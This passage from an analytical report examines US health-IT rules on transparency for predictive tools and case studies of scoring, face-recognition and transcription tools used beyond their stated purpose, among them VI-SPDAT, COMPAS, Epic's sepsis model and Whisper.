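| Developer and source of funding | The records company built the score, and a health insurer paid for it. |
| Output | The probability that a patient returns within 30 days |
| Intended use, patients and users | Discharge nurses use it to plan follow-up calls to adults leaving general wards. |
| Out-of-scope uses | Do not use it to decide how long a patient stays. |
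| Known risks and limits | It is less accurate for people who have recently moved to the area. |
| Training data and inputs | 40,000 stays at six hospitals in Ohio; the inputs include age and past admissions. |
| Validation and performance | Its results on patients from a seventh hospital |
| Maintenance and monitoring | The company checks its accuracy every year. |

A manager who wanted to use the score on the maternity ward could see from the third row that the company had not built it for those patients. But a company could put the attributes behind a link instead of displaying them directly. A nurse would then see the score every day but might never see the out-of-scope uses.

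The rule covered a wide range of tools. According to Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform*, a tool was "predictive" if it derived relationships from training data and then produced a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. It could take the form of an alert, a patient list or a reminder. A risk calculator with five inputs would count if its weights were derived from past patients' records, and so would a language model that recommended treatments. A points score that a committee of doctors had agreed on from experience would not count.

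The rule required companies to fill in the attributes only for tools they supplied as part of their own product. For anyone else's tools, the software had to have fields where a hospital or another company could enter the information, but those fields could stay empty.

ONC expected hospitals to choose better tools once they could compare them. AHIMA, an association of health-information professionals, describes the attributes in its guide *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* as a way for organisations to judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. For example, ONC estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because more hospitals would use models that catch more cases.

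### Four reasons to drop it

The health department proposed to remove all the attributes in a notice that the Federal Register (2025) printed on 29 December 2025. It also proposed to end a related duty on companies to manage the risks of their predictive tools. An executive order from January 2025 had told agencies to review whatever they had done under an earlier order on AI safety. ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the attributes six months before that earlier order, but thought their aims were similar. It then gave four further reasons:

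1. **Nobody seemed to use the attributes.** Software companies had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to engage with them during care. ONC added that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. Nor did it have any that the requirement had improved care, for example by leading a hospital to remove an untested algorithm.
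2. **The savings had not appeared.** ONC had found no research showing that the attributes helped hospitals evaluate AI or use it well.
3. **The rule treated similar products differently.** The record companies' trade association had complained that strict requirements applied to certified software but not to the many other technology firms selling health AI. ONC conceded that its powers were too limited to treat them all alike.
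4. **The rule held back innovation.** Developers had told ONC that the requirements were a burden and slowed their work.

Three of these reasons rest largely on what the regulated companies told ONC. The companies had an obvious interest in the answer, but they may still be right. Busy clinicians probably do ignore links to technical background. Participants in the experiment with medical questions likewise rarely opened the sources they later said they had relied on.

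Some of the burden was also real but had little to do with usage guidance. Certified software had to support predictive tools that used any item in a standard national set of patient data, including the type of a patient's phone number. ONC proposed to shorten that list to the items tools were likely to need, which it could have done while keeping the attributes.

### California's answer

In a letter of 27 February 2026, the California Department of Justice (2026), under Attorney General Rob Bonta, replied to each reason. Its main evidence against the first reason came from its own inquiry into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic disparities when they use commercial decision tools. Many hospitals reported relying on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how vendors had built their models, because vendors kept important information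 secret. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether bias persisted.

These answers show that hospitals needed information, but not that they used the attributes. Bonta's office opened the inquiry in August 2022, more than two years before the attributes existed, and the letter doesn't separate later answers from earlier ones or give the number of hospitals.

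The attributes could solve only part of the problem the hospitals described, since the vendor writes them too. A hospital that reads "validated at a seventh hospital" is still relying on the vendor's claim. Bonta accepts that model cards can be inadequate or misleading, but would rather improve them than abolish them. He mentions a Texas settlement with a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products.

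The letter also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a partnership of health systems and technology companies. The survey received over 150 responses from members, and about 90% rated transparency about AI as important. Support was particularly high for publishing models' limitations and risks.

This is weak evidence about hospitals' behaviour. The coalition's members had already joined a group devoted to the subject, and they included technology firms, academics and consultants as well as health systems. It is also easy to call transparency important, and someone could sincerely do so without ever opening an attribute.

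According to the letter, the coalition also deployed its own model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, one of the largest in the country. This is slightly closer to evidence of behaviour, since those systems presumably had to make some effort to take part, but Bonta does not report what their staff did with the cards.

He objected that ONC had offered no evidence for its second reason beyond repeating that it had found none. He answered the third by arguing that certification marks a product as trustworthy and so influences the wider market, and he accused ONC of using a "lowest common denominator" theory. His answer to the third reason seems fair, because unequal treatment could also justify extending the requirement to other companies, though ONC lacked the power to do that by itself.

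On innovation, he answered that the proposal considered the burdens on developers but not those on hospitals. Federal rules against discrimination require a hospital to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as a patient's race, sex, age or disability. The attributes included whether a tool used particular demographic data, and without them each hospital has to ask each vendor for that information.

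Bonta's examples of biased tools support the case for transparency better than the case for statements of intended use. The University of California San Francisco reported bias in a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book their slots. Poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. Information about the model's inputs and training data might have warned the clinics, but a list of out-of-scope uses would not have, because they were using the model for its intended purpose.

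### The final rule

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, it removed 14, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. It still removed all the requirements on attributes and risk management for predictive tools, as planned. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027.

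ONC's reasons had shifted slightly by then. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, but ONC went ahead with it while acknowledging that transparency was valuable.

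The number of opposing comments shouldn't count for much, because people who comment on a regulation are not a random sample of those it affects. Some commenters made a more important point, that the attributes' real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. A nurse on a night shift can't do much with a description of training data, but a committee deciding whether to buy or switch on a tool can ask for more tests or refuse it. Even if clinicians never opened the attributes, one careful reader on such a committee could protect patients throughout the hospital.

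In its 2025 notice, ONC said it had originally assumed that the attributes would help both health care organisations and professionals decide whether to adopt or use a tool. The point about clinicians' lack of time applies only to the professionals.

The reference to other regulators is also weak. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision tools inside health-record software fall outside the FDA's device review. The only federal protection for those tools is the nondiscrimination rule, which does not cover a tool that works equally badly for everyone. That rule requires the hospital, not the vendor, to look for tools that might discriminate.

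ONC estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year in perpetuity, discounted at 7%. This total covers all the criteria the rule removed or revised, so it is hard to tell how much of the savings comes from the attributes. The estimate is also a forecast, like the $3 billion that ONC once expected hospitals to save on sepsis.

In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also argues that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. This may well happen, but a hospital choosing between five predictive tools will find it harder to compare them if their suppliers no longer have to answer the same 31 questions.

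The EHR Association (2026), the trade body whose complaint ONC had cited, was pleased that the agency had adopted several of its recommendations. Its first statement did not mention the attributes.

### Did anyone read the attributes?

Nobody outside the hospitals and software companies can say how many people read the attributes. A safety committee that reads them at a meeting leaves no public record, and a company that logs clicks on a link has no duty to publish the counts. Without such counts, we can't infer much from ONC's lack of evidence.

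A calculation with invented figures shows the difference this makes. Suppose it is equally likely at first that hospitals widely used the attributes and that they ignored them. If nobody is counting, widespread use might have only a 10% chance of producing public evidence within a year. Finding no evidence then lowers the probability of widespread use from 50% to about 47%:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

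If companies had to publish how often people opened the attributes, any widespread use might have a 95% chance of showing up. Finding no sign of it would then lower the probability of widespread use to about 5%. ONC could have asked for these counts, since the 2024 rule also set up a programme under which companies report on their certified software.

There is a little evidence that the rule had begun to change how some hospitals documented AI, including tools they had built themselves. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a handbook on governing AI in academic medical centres, makes the attributes a required item when a hospital considers a clinical AI tool. It also says that several large centres adopted model cards because of the rule. It gives no figures, and these centres have far more expertise than an ordinary hospital.

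The predicted savings on sepsis covered ten years, but ONC proposed to remove the attributes less than a year after hospitals began to receive them. Many hospitals would not have bought a major new system in that time, and researchers would hardly have had time to collect data and publish a study.

The unequal treatment that developers complained about could have helped researchers, because many hospitals probably used both predictive tools from certified suppliers, which came with attributes, and tools from other companies, which often didn't. A study could have compared how often hospitals tested, restricted or switched off each kind. The two groups would have differed in other ways too, so the study would have been less reliable than a randomised trial, but much better than no data.

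If ONC was right that clinicians rarely opened the attributes, the guidance existed but did not reach them. That would be a good reason to move the most important line, such as an out-of-scope use, next to the score, but not to stop requiring suppliers to write the information down. Committees still need to read it, and designers need the text in order to display it.

### What hospitals can ask for instead

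Under the final rule, vendors can still supply the attributes, and hospitals can still require them by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends making all 31 a condition of purchase and requiring them again with every update. Pennic reports that companies will no longer have to keep the information current, so without the second requirement, a hospital in 2028 could be reading a description of the tool's 2025 version.

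Vendors have already written the attributes for existing tools, so continuing to supply them should be fairly cheap. If a vendor refuses, a hospital might reasonably wonder why. The contract could also require:

- notice before the vendor changes a tool's intended use, inputs or threshold
- permission to test the tool on the hospital's own patients and share the results with other hospitals
- a log of how often staff open the attributes, which would supply the figures ONC never had

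The handbook for academic centres will need a similar change. It currently tells hospitals that a vendor who won't provide the attributes is breaking the certification requirements. From 28 December that will no longer hold, and hospitals will have to cite their own contracts instead.

Hospitals will also have to do more of the monitoring. The blog Nonalgorithmic advises them to record which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The AI may have been right to pass doubtful cases to a person, so the 58% is not an error rate. Without records of the reviews, nobody would know how much the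 reviewers changed the outcomes.

A large hospital group can probably get most of these terms, since a vendor won't want to lose its business. A small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. It could buy software jointly with other hospitals, or ask for the documents a larger customer has already obtained. The federal requirement gave small hospitals the same 31 answers as everyone else without negotiation, so they probably have the most to lose from its removal.

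## Scoring and matching tools used beyond their purpose

American authorities and hospitals use scores to help decide who gets a home, how long an offender stays in prison and which patients a nurse should see first. Problems with five of these tools are well documented. In some cases the users lacked a fact that only the supplier knew, and in others they had the relevant warning in writing.

### A questionnaire that became a queue for housing

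The VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) is a questionnaire that can be used without a computer. A caseworker or volunteer reads out questions to a homeless person for about seven minutes and adds up the points, to a maximum of 17. The person gets one point each for being 60 or older, sleeping outdoors, and having at least four contacts with hospitals, crisis services or the police in six months.

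OrgCode, a small consulting firm, and Community Solutions, a housing charity, created the questionnaire in 2013. According to OrgCode, they made it for a campaign to house 100,000 people, as a quick way to identify those most in need. Staff were then supposed to carry out a proper assessment, and OrgCode sold training in a longer questionnaire, the SPDAT, for this purpose.

Federal policy soon widened the use of the short version. In 2012 the US housing department required the local bodies it funds to use a central intake system but did not prescribe a tool, according to Moses and Oliva's *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (2022). The VI-SPDAT was free and ready to use, and by 2015 it had spread to at least 39 states. That year the department called the evidence for such tools "limited", according to The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023),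 but it still listed the VI-SPDAT as one way to meet its requirement.

The authors did state the most important limit. In an appendix to the 2015 form, OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015), they wrote that the tool "does not make decisions; it informs decisions". But a caseworker adding up the points saw these recommendations beside the total:

- 0–3 points: no housing intervention
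- 4–7 points: an assessment for rapid re-housing (short-term help with rent)
- 8 points or more: an assessment for permanent supportive housing (a subsidised home with support services)

Someone with five or ten points was due a further assessment, but someone with three was not, so the total alone very nearly decided that person's case.

OrgCode later contradicted other parts of the form, first in its *Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) Version 3 Workbook* (2020) and then in a 2021 message on its website.

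| Subject | The 2015 form | OrgCode's later position |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None required | Only authorised people who have watched the training video should use it (2020) |
| Severity of need | The survey quickly shows whether it is high, moderate or low | The survey does not determine it (2020) |
| Federal rule requiring an assessment tool | The VI-SPDAT meets it | The VI-SPDAT was never designed to be an assessment tool (2021) |
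| Type of housing | Each band of scores points to one | The survey should not decide it (2020) |

In Los Angeles, staff known as matchers fill each vacancy by starting with the highest scores and working down until they find somebody who meets the building's criteria, according to two matchers in The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023). Staff could ask for exceptions, such as for someone dying of cancer who hadn't been homeless for long. One matcher said some case managers were notorious for giving everybody a 17.

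The Markup, a news site, analysed more than 130,000 of the city's surveys. These are the shares of people who scored high enough for the top priority group in 2021:

| Age | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 67% | 56% | 46% |
| 25 and over | 39% | 35% | 33% |

These gaps don't prove that Black people got less housing. In 2018 the city's homelessness agency reported that Black people were slightly overrepresented in its permanent housing programmes compared with their share of the homeless population, and Latino people slightly underrepresented. The agency's data also counted people who had found a home by themselves as housed, so reporters couldn't trace the outcome of each score.

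One group may also score lower because it really is in less danger. The best evidence on this comes from CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), which linked past scores to county records of jail, hospital stays, psychiatric holds and deaths. The VI-SPDAT was not much better than a random guess at predicting who would suffer one of these events. Black and Latino clients also tended to score lower than White clients even when they were more likely to come to harm later.

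*Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) compared scores in the Portland, Seattle and Roanoke areas. Among single adults, 34.9% of White people and 31.0% of people of colour scored 8 or more. In the paper's statistical model, the odds of a high score were 24% lower for people of colour. The paper describes this as "32% less likely", but 32% is how much higher the odds were for White people. For families, it found no significant gap overall.

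Part of the explanation may be how personal the questions are. Dennis Culhane, who studies social policy at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to The Markup that Black people are more reluctant to describe their dealings with doctors and the police. Chantel Jones, a Black woman who spent most of four years in a Los Angeles shelter, at first scored too low for housing, and her case manager couldn't tell her why. She later answered the questions again with somebody she trusted more, said more about her drinking and mental health, and got a higher score. About a year later, she moved into a studio flat.

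This case began in the second of the three categories set out earlier (guidance that is absent, unclear or contradicted, or ignored), because the guidance was unclear and the form's score box contradicted it. The tool's developers later gave much plainer warnings. In 2016 Community Solutions wrote about a "Robot Trap", the false belief that the tool could replace human judgement, and the 2020 workbook has a page headed "Let's Set the Record Straight". OrgCode complains that communities were going to use the tool however they wanted. By 2020 this was probably true of many, but they had built their procedures around a form that said they needed no training.

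OrgCode also argues that critics fault the tool for not doing things it was never designed to do. That reasonably answers complaints about who eventually got a home. But the tool was designed to find the most vulnerable people, and in Los Angeles it could hardly do that. A caseworker who followed every instruction in the workbook would still have sent many of the wrong people for a full assessment, and better guidance could not have changed that.

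In December 2020, OrgCode announced in *The Time Seems Right* that it wanted to retire the VI-SPDAT, but not immediately, because many local systems depended on the tool and might "come to a grinding halt" without it. A few months later, the firm conceded that giving the tool away to anyone, with users assuming all the risk, was "potentially a mistake", and that it should have insisted on consistent training.

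Withdrawing a bad score can also do harm if nothing replaces it. Moses and Oliva point out that the older alternative gave caseworkers complete discretion, so a person's chances could depend on which caseworker they got.

The Los Angeles researchers produced a 19-question replacement, which raised their measure of accuracy by 11% and cut measured racial bias from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black clients and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino clients. They also gave firmer guidance that staff should not use it at a first meeting, that nobody should set a minimum score for eligibility, and that the score ranks people by vulnerability but does not indicate which kind of housing suits them.

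The city now uses the new tool for adults. But *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, an advertisement for courses in April 2026, says the assessment can help connect a person to "the right type of housing". This may be loose wording, but the researchers had warned against using the score on its own for that purpose. Other places haven't replaced the old questionnaire. In mid-2026 Bitfocus, which runs data systems for homelessness services, was still telling users of one local system which version of the VI-SPDAT to give each client.

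### Risk scores in the courtroom

Probation officers use the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) to score offenders on matters such as criminal history, work, family and friends. It is meant to help officers plan treatment and decide how closely to supervise each offender. On page 3 of the manual, Don Andrews and James Bonta write that the LSI-R "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

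Judges saw the scores anyway, because probation officers put them in the reports that courts receive before sentencing. Anthony Malenchik, a young man in Indiana, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. His report gave a score of 41, in the "High Risk/Needs" category. The judge mentioned the high score twice and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

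Malenchik appealed, and the state's supreme court unanimously upheld the sentence. Dickson (2010), in *Malenchik v. State*, wrote that the judge had enough other reasons for it, including Malenchik's long record and the fact that he committed the offence while on probation. The case therefore shows a questionable use of the score but no demonstrated harm. Because the transcript lacks punctuation at the crucial point, it is unclear what the score contributed. The judge may have meant that the score showed a high risk of reoffending, or only that it showed what Malenchik needed to work on.

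The court quoted the manual's limit and turned it into a rule. A judge may not treat the score as an aggravating circumstance or use it to set the length of a sentence, but may use it to decide how the offender serves that sentence. The distinction is not entirely clear, because the court's examples of permitted uses include deciding whether to suspend part of the sentence. A judge can't use a high score to add a seventh year to a six-year term, but can consider it when deciding whether the offender spends four or six of those years in prison, before any reduction for good behaviour.

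The guidance in this case was clear, but it was in a manual for the people who administer the test, and nothing in the opinion suggests that the trial judge had seen page 3. The ruling gave Indiana's judges a published statement of the limit, and Case Clips (2010), a digest from the state's courts, shows that another ruling repeated the limit almost at once. The decision also encouraged courts to use the scores more. Indiana Court Times (2011) presented it as an endorsement of such tools and noted that Indiana was among the first states to adopt a system-wide one.

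Wisconsin officials use COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Prosecutors there said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The pre-sentence report given to the judge included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge still cited the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

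This looks like ignored guidance, but the judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The state's supreme court accepted this in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed courts to go on considering the scores, within limits similar to Indiana's, but required every report containing one to carry written warnings:

- The supplier keeps secret how the program weighs its inputs.
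- The scores describe groups of offenders, not the individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- It was developed to help the corrections department with decisions after sentencing.

The last warning properly states the tool's intended use, and the one about Wisconsin describes the kind of gap a supplier should disclose. The others give a judge reasons for doubt without explaining what to do about it. A judge who learns that some studies have raised questions about bias still can't tell whether to discount a high score slightly or disregard it.

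An earlier Wisconsin case, described in ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin et al., 2016), comes closest to showing how much a score can add to a sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge saw his high COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. At a later hearing, Tim Brennan, who had created COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term by six months, to 18 months, saying he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

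### Face matches that police treated as identifications

Amazon's Rekognition is a general image-analysis service that can compare a face with a gallery of photographs. The customer sets a similarity threshold, above which the software reports a match. In 2018 the default was 80%. (This measures how alike two faces look to the software. It is not the probability that they belong to the same person.)

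In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used that default to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but 39% of the false matches.

Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for recognising things like hot dogs and chairs, and that police should use a much higher setting, first mentioning 95% and then recommending 99%. When its staff repeated the test at 99% with a gallery of about 850,000 faces, they reported no false matches, although false matches normally become more likely as a gallery grows.

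Amazon's advice seems to have been good, but the default contradicted it. A police officer who didn't change the settings got the threshold meant for recognizing objects such as hot dogs. Amazon could have asked customers what they were using the service for and set the threshold accordingly.

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's first police customers for face recognition, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not use a threshold. Its officers saw the five most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. In 2020 Amazon stopped offering face recognition to the police for a year, and in 2021 extended the ban indefinitely.

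The best-known wrongful arrest, that of Robert Williams, involved different software and a much more prominent warning. In 2018, a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Michigan's state police ran a search on the thief's face using a still from the security video, and the software returned Williams as a possible match. The report they sent to Detroit police stated in capital letters that it was "an investigative lead only" and not probable cause for an arrest.

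A detective then showed a security contractor a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's, and she picked him out. She had not been in the shop and had only watched the same video. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The police had clear guidance and failed to follow it, so this case belongs with the ignored warnings. But the warning ruled out an arrest based on the match alone without specifying what further evidence would be enough, so the detective could claim to have done more than rely on the match. When Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 in 2024, it agreed to a more useful rule. Its officers may no longer arrest someone based on a face match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one, without independent evidence. The city also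 agreed to review its face-recognition cases back to 2017.

Other forces have similar policies and often break them. For *Arrested by AI* (2025), the Washington Post examined records from 23 police departments. Fifteen had arrested people whom software had picked out, without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own rules. One officer's report described an unconfirmed result as a "100% match". In March 2026 the broadcaster WDAY reported that a Tennessee woman had spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to link her to a bank fraud. Her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time.

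The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025 that tests commissioned by the British government had found more false matches for women and Black people in searches of the national police database. Police chiefs raised the match threshold to reduce this bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained about losing leads. The chiefs reversed the change about a month later, even though they knew about the bias.

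### The sepsis alert that missed two patients in three

Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record software in the United States, offers a model that alerts staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using it for its intended purpose, but they lacked reliable information about how well it would work on their own patients.

Epic's engineers had built the model with records of 405,000 visits to three health systems from 2013 to 2015. The company told customers that the model's "area under the curve" was 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Little other information about the model's performance was public.

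Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They used records of 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve of only 0.63. With the hospital's alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, they got these results:

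| | Number of stays |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model flagged the patient | 843 (33%) |
| Model missed the patient | 1,709 (67%) |
| All stays with an alert | 6,971 |
| Alerts that were right | 843 of 6,971 (12%) |

Doctors recognised many of the missed patients without the model, so not all 1,709 went untreated. But they also recognised many of the patients it caught. Of the 2,552 patients, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. That share is a much better measure of what the alert could add.

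Staff had little chance of noticing the missed cases. A nurse who trusted the software might reasonably have found the lack of an alert mildly reassuring. It took a study of every patient's records to show that it was little reason for reassurance.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the threshold would have changed the numbers in the table, and a lower one would have both caught more patients and raised more false alarms. But the area under the curve doesn't depend on the threshold, so this can't explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures. A more likely explanation is that Epic had defined sepsis differently, partly by billing codes. The model also used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors who already suspected an infection.

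The most important guidance was missing here. Epic could have told hospitals how it defined sepsis, that the score relied partly on treatment already under way, and that they should measure missed cases themselves before turning on the alert.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022, the health news site STAT reported. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. These changes improved both the product and its guidance, though a small hospital may not have enough sepsis cases to follow the advice. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) later confirmed the original model's timing problem. On predictions made before doctors had begun to act on their own suspicions, the model did about as well as chance.

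### A forecast of cost that decided who got care

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments. They chose the patients with an algorithm that predicted how much each person's care would cost the following year.

If a tool uses cost as a substitute for need, a Black patient and a White patient with the same illnesses would get different scores. Black patients tend to have less access to care even when they are insured, so less money is spent on them, as the California Department of Justice explains in its letter defending the hospital rule. Cost is a tempting substitute because sick people generally cost more to treat and insurers keep good records of spending.

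Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward every patient in the top 3% of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. If the hospital had chosen equally sick patients regardless of race, the Black share of those put forward would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

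The algorithm's makers had trained it to predict cost, and it did so about equally well for both races, so a conventional test of accuracy would not have revealed a problem. The error was using the prediction to decide who was sickest.

It is harder to say whose error this was. Optum, the company behind the algorithm, responded that its model was highly predictive of cost, as designed, and that hospitals were meant to consider it along with other information. The hospital asked doctors to review patients with somewhat lower scores, but it put those with the highest scores forward automatically. Customers probably knew roughly that the score was about cost, and looking for expensive patients makes some sense in a programme meant to save money. But they also needed to know that patients with the same score might not be equally ill.

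The guidance is therefore best described as unclear. Optum could have prevented much of the misunderstanding with a note such as "This score predicts spending. Patients who have trouble getting care will score too low for how sick they are." But a supplier would have to compare scores with illness by race before writing that note, and apparently no one had done so before the researchers.

To remedy this, Obermeyer's team worked with the company to change the product so that it predicted a mixture of health and cost instead. They tested the new version on the company's national data, which covered about 3.7 million patients. Under the original version, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The new version reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

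### What case reports can and cannot show

These cases show that people misuse scores in serious decisions, sometimes where the guidance failed. The limit on the LSI-R appeared in a manual written for somebody else. The Detroit detective had the warning, but it didn't include instructions on what to do next. A supplier can act on these details without knowing how common the failure is.

Case reports can't show how often harm occurs, because people write them when something has gone wrong. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 organisations receive clear guidance and 2% of them cause serious harm, while 100 organisations receive none and 6% do. The organisations with guidance are a third as likely to cause harm, but they account for 20 of the 26 harmful cases. Someone who read only the reports of those cases might therefore conclude that guidance is useless.

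Large collections of incidents have the same weakness. Hadan and colleagues analysed 202 incidents from a public repository that relies on contributors to find and submit them. The researchers also included cases that had only prompted an investigation or public criticism, so even a complete count would not show how many incidents caused harm.

The Epic and Obermeyer studies are better in this respect because they covered thousands of patients, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and could therefore measure how often the tool failed. But each covered only one institution, and neither compared hospitals with good guidance to hospitals with none. They can show that a tool missed patients or misjudged their needs, but not how many of those failures a better usage statement would have prevented.

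The judge in Zilly's case estimated the sentence he would have passed without the score, which gives a rough comparison. Few decision-makers do this, and such an estimate depends on one person's memory and candour. Loomis's judge said the score had made no difference to the sentence, and nobody can check either judge's account.

Police departments could produce much better evidence by keeping ordinary records. The Washington Post could count the departments that had made arrests without independent evidence, but not the searches that led to no arrest or the officers who followed the rules, because few departments record these. If departments logged each search, the threshold, the other evidence and the outcome, researchers could compare those that have a rule like Detroit's with those that don't.

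## Transcription tools and chatbots used beyond their purpose

Unlike a risk score, a program that writes text can make up a drug, a law or a court case. Three well-documented examples are a transcription model used in medicine, a city's chatbot for businesses, and chatbots that invent court decisions. In each case somebody had published a warning, but the people who most needed it did not always see it.

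### Whisper in the consulting room

OpenAI released its speech-to-text model, Whisper, in September 2022. Anyone can download it, and developers can also pay to use a copy on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's Hugging Face model card, *whisper-large-v3-turbo*, lists AI researchers as the primary intended users but says developers may also find the model useful, especially for English.

In Whisper's model card, OpenAI recommends against using the model in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and strongly recommends testing it in a particular setting before deploying it there. It also warns that a transcript may include words nobody spoke. OpenAI hypothesizes that the model predicts the next word while transcribing the sound, so a prediction can end up in the transcript.

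However, the card does not mention medicine. Doctors use each other's notes to choose treatments, so writing them probably counts as high-risk, but a company could argue that its software only takes notes and a person makes the decisions. The limit is also weaker for developers who download the model. According to Fox, in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, OpenAI prohibits certain high-stakes uses of the copy it hosts, but only recommends against them for the downloadable copy.

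In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured how often Whisper invents text. They took 13,140 short clips from interviews with Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In spring 2023 they ran every clip through Whisper twice, looked for added text that differed between the two runs, and checked the candidates by hand. They found invented phrases or sentences in 312 of the 26,280 transcripts (1.2%), which came from 187 of the clips (1.4%). The true figure is probably higher, because this method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs.

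Of the 312 transcripts, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or illness, or a link to a website. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that the boy "killed a number of people". Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of clips) than for the others (1.2%), probably because people with aphasia pause for longer. A clinic that treats stroke patients therefore has more reason to worry than most.

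The 1.2% rate is per clip, and the clips averaged only about ten seconds. A fifteen-minute consultation contains 90 stretches of that length. If each independently had a 1.2% chance of an invention, the chance of at least one in the consultation would be 1 − 0.988^90, or about 66%. Most of those inventions would be harmless, and the figure applies to the spring 2023 version. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips that December, only 12 still produced inventions.

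By then, Whisper was already in use in medicine. In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, reported for the Associated Press that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from a company called Nabla. It had transcribed an estimated seven million visits. (Schellmann was also one of the researchers on the *Careless Whisper* study, so the two are not fully independent.)

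Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve each note, but it erased the original audio for what it called data safety reasons. A doctor who wondered whether a patient had mentioned chest pain had no recording to check and had to rely on her memory. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

Burke and Schellmann do not report that any patient was injured, and they point out that it is hard to know how the transcripts affect patients because consultations are confidential. The case still shows a serious risk and a missing safeguard.

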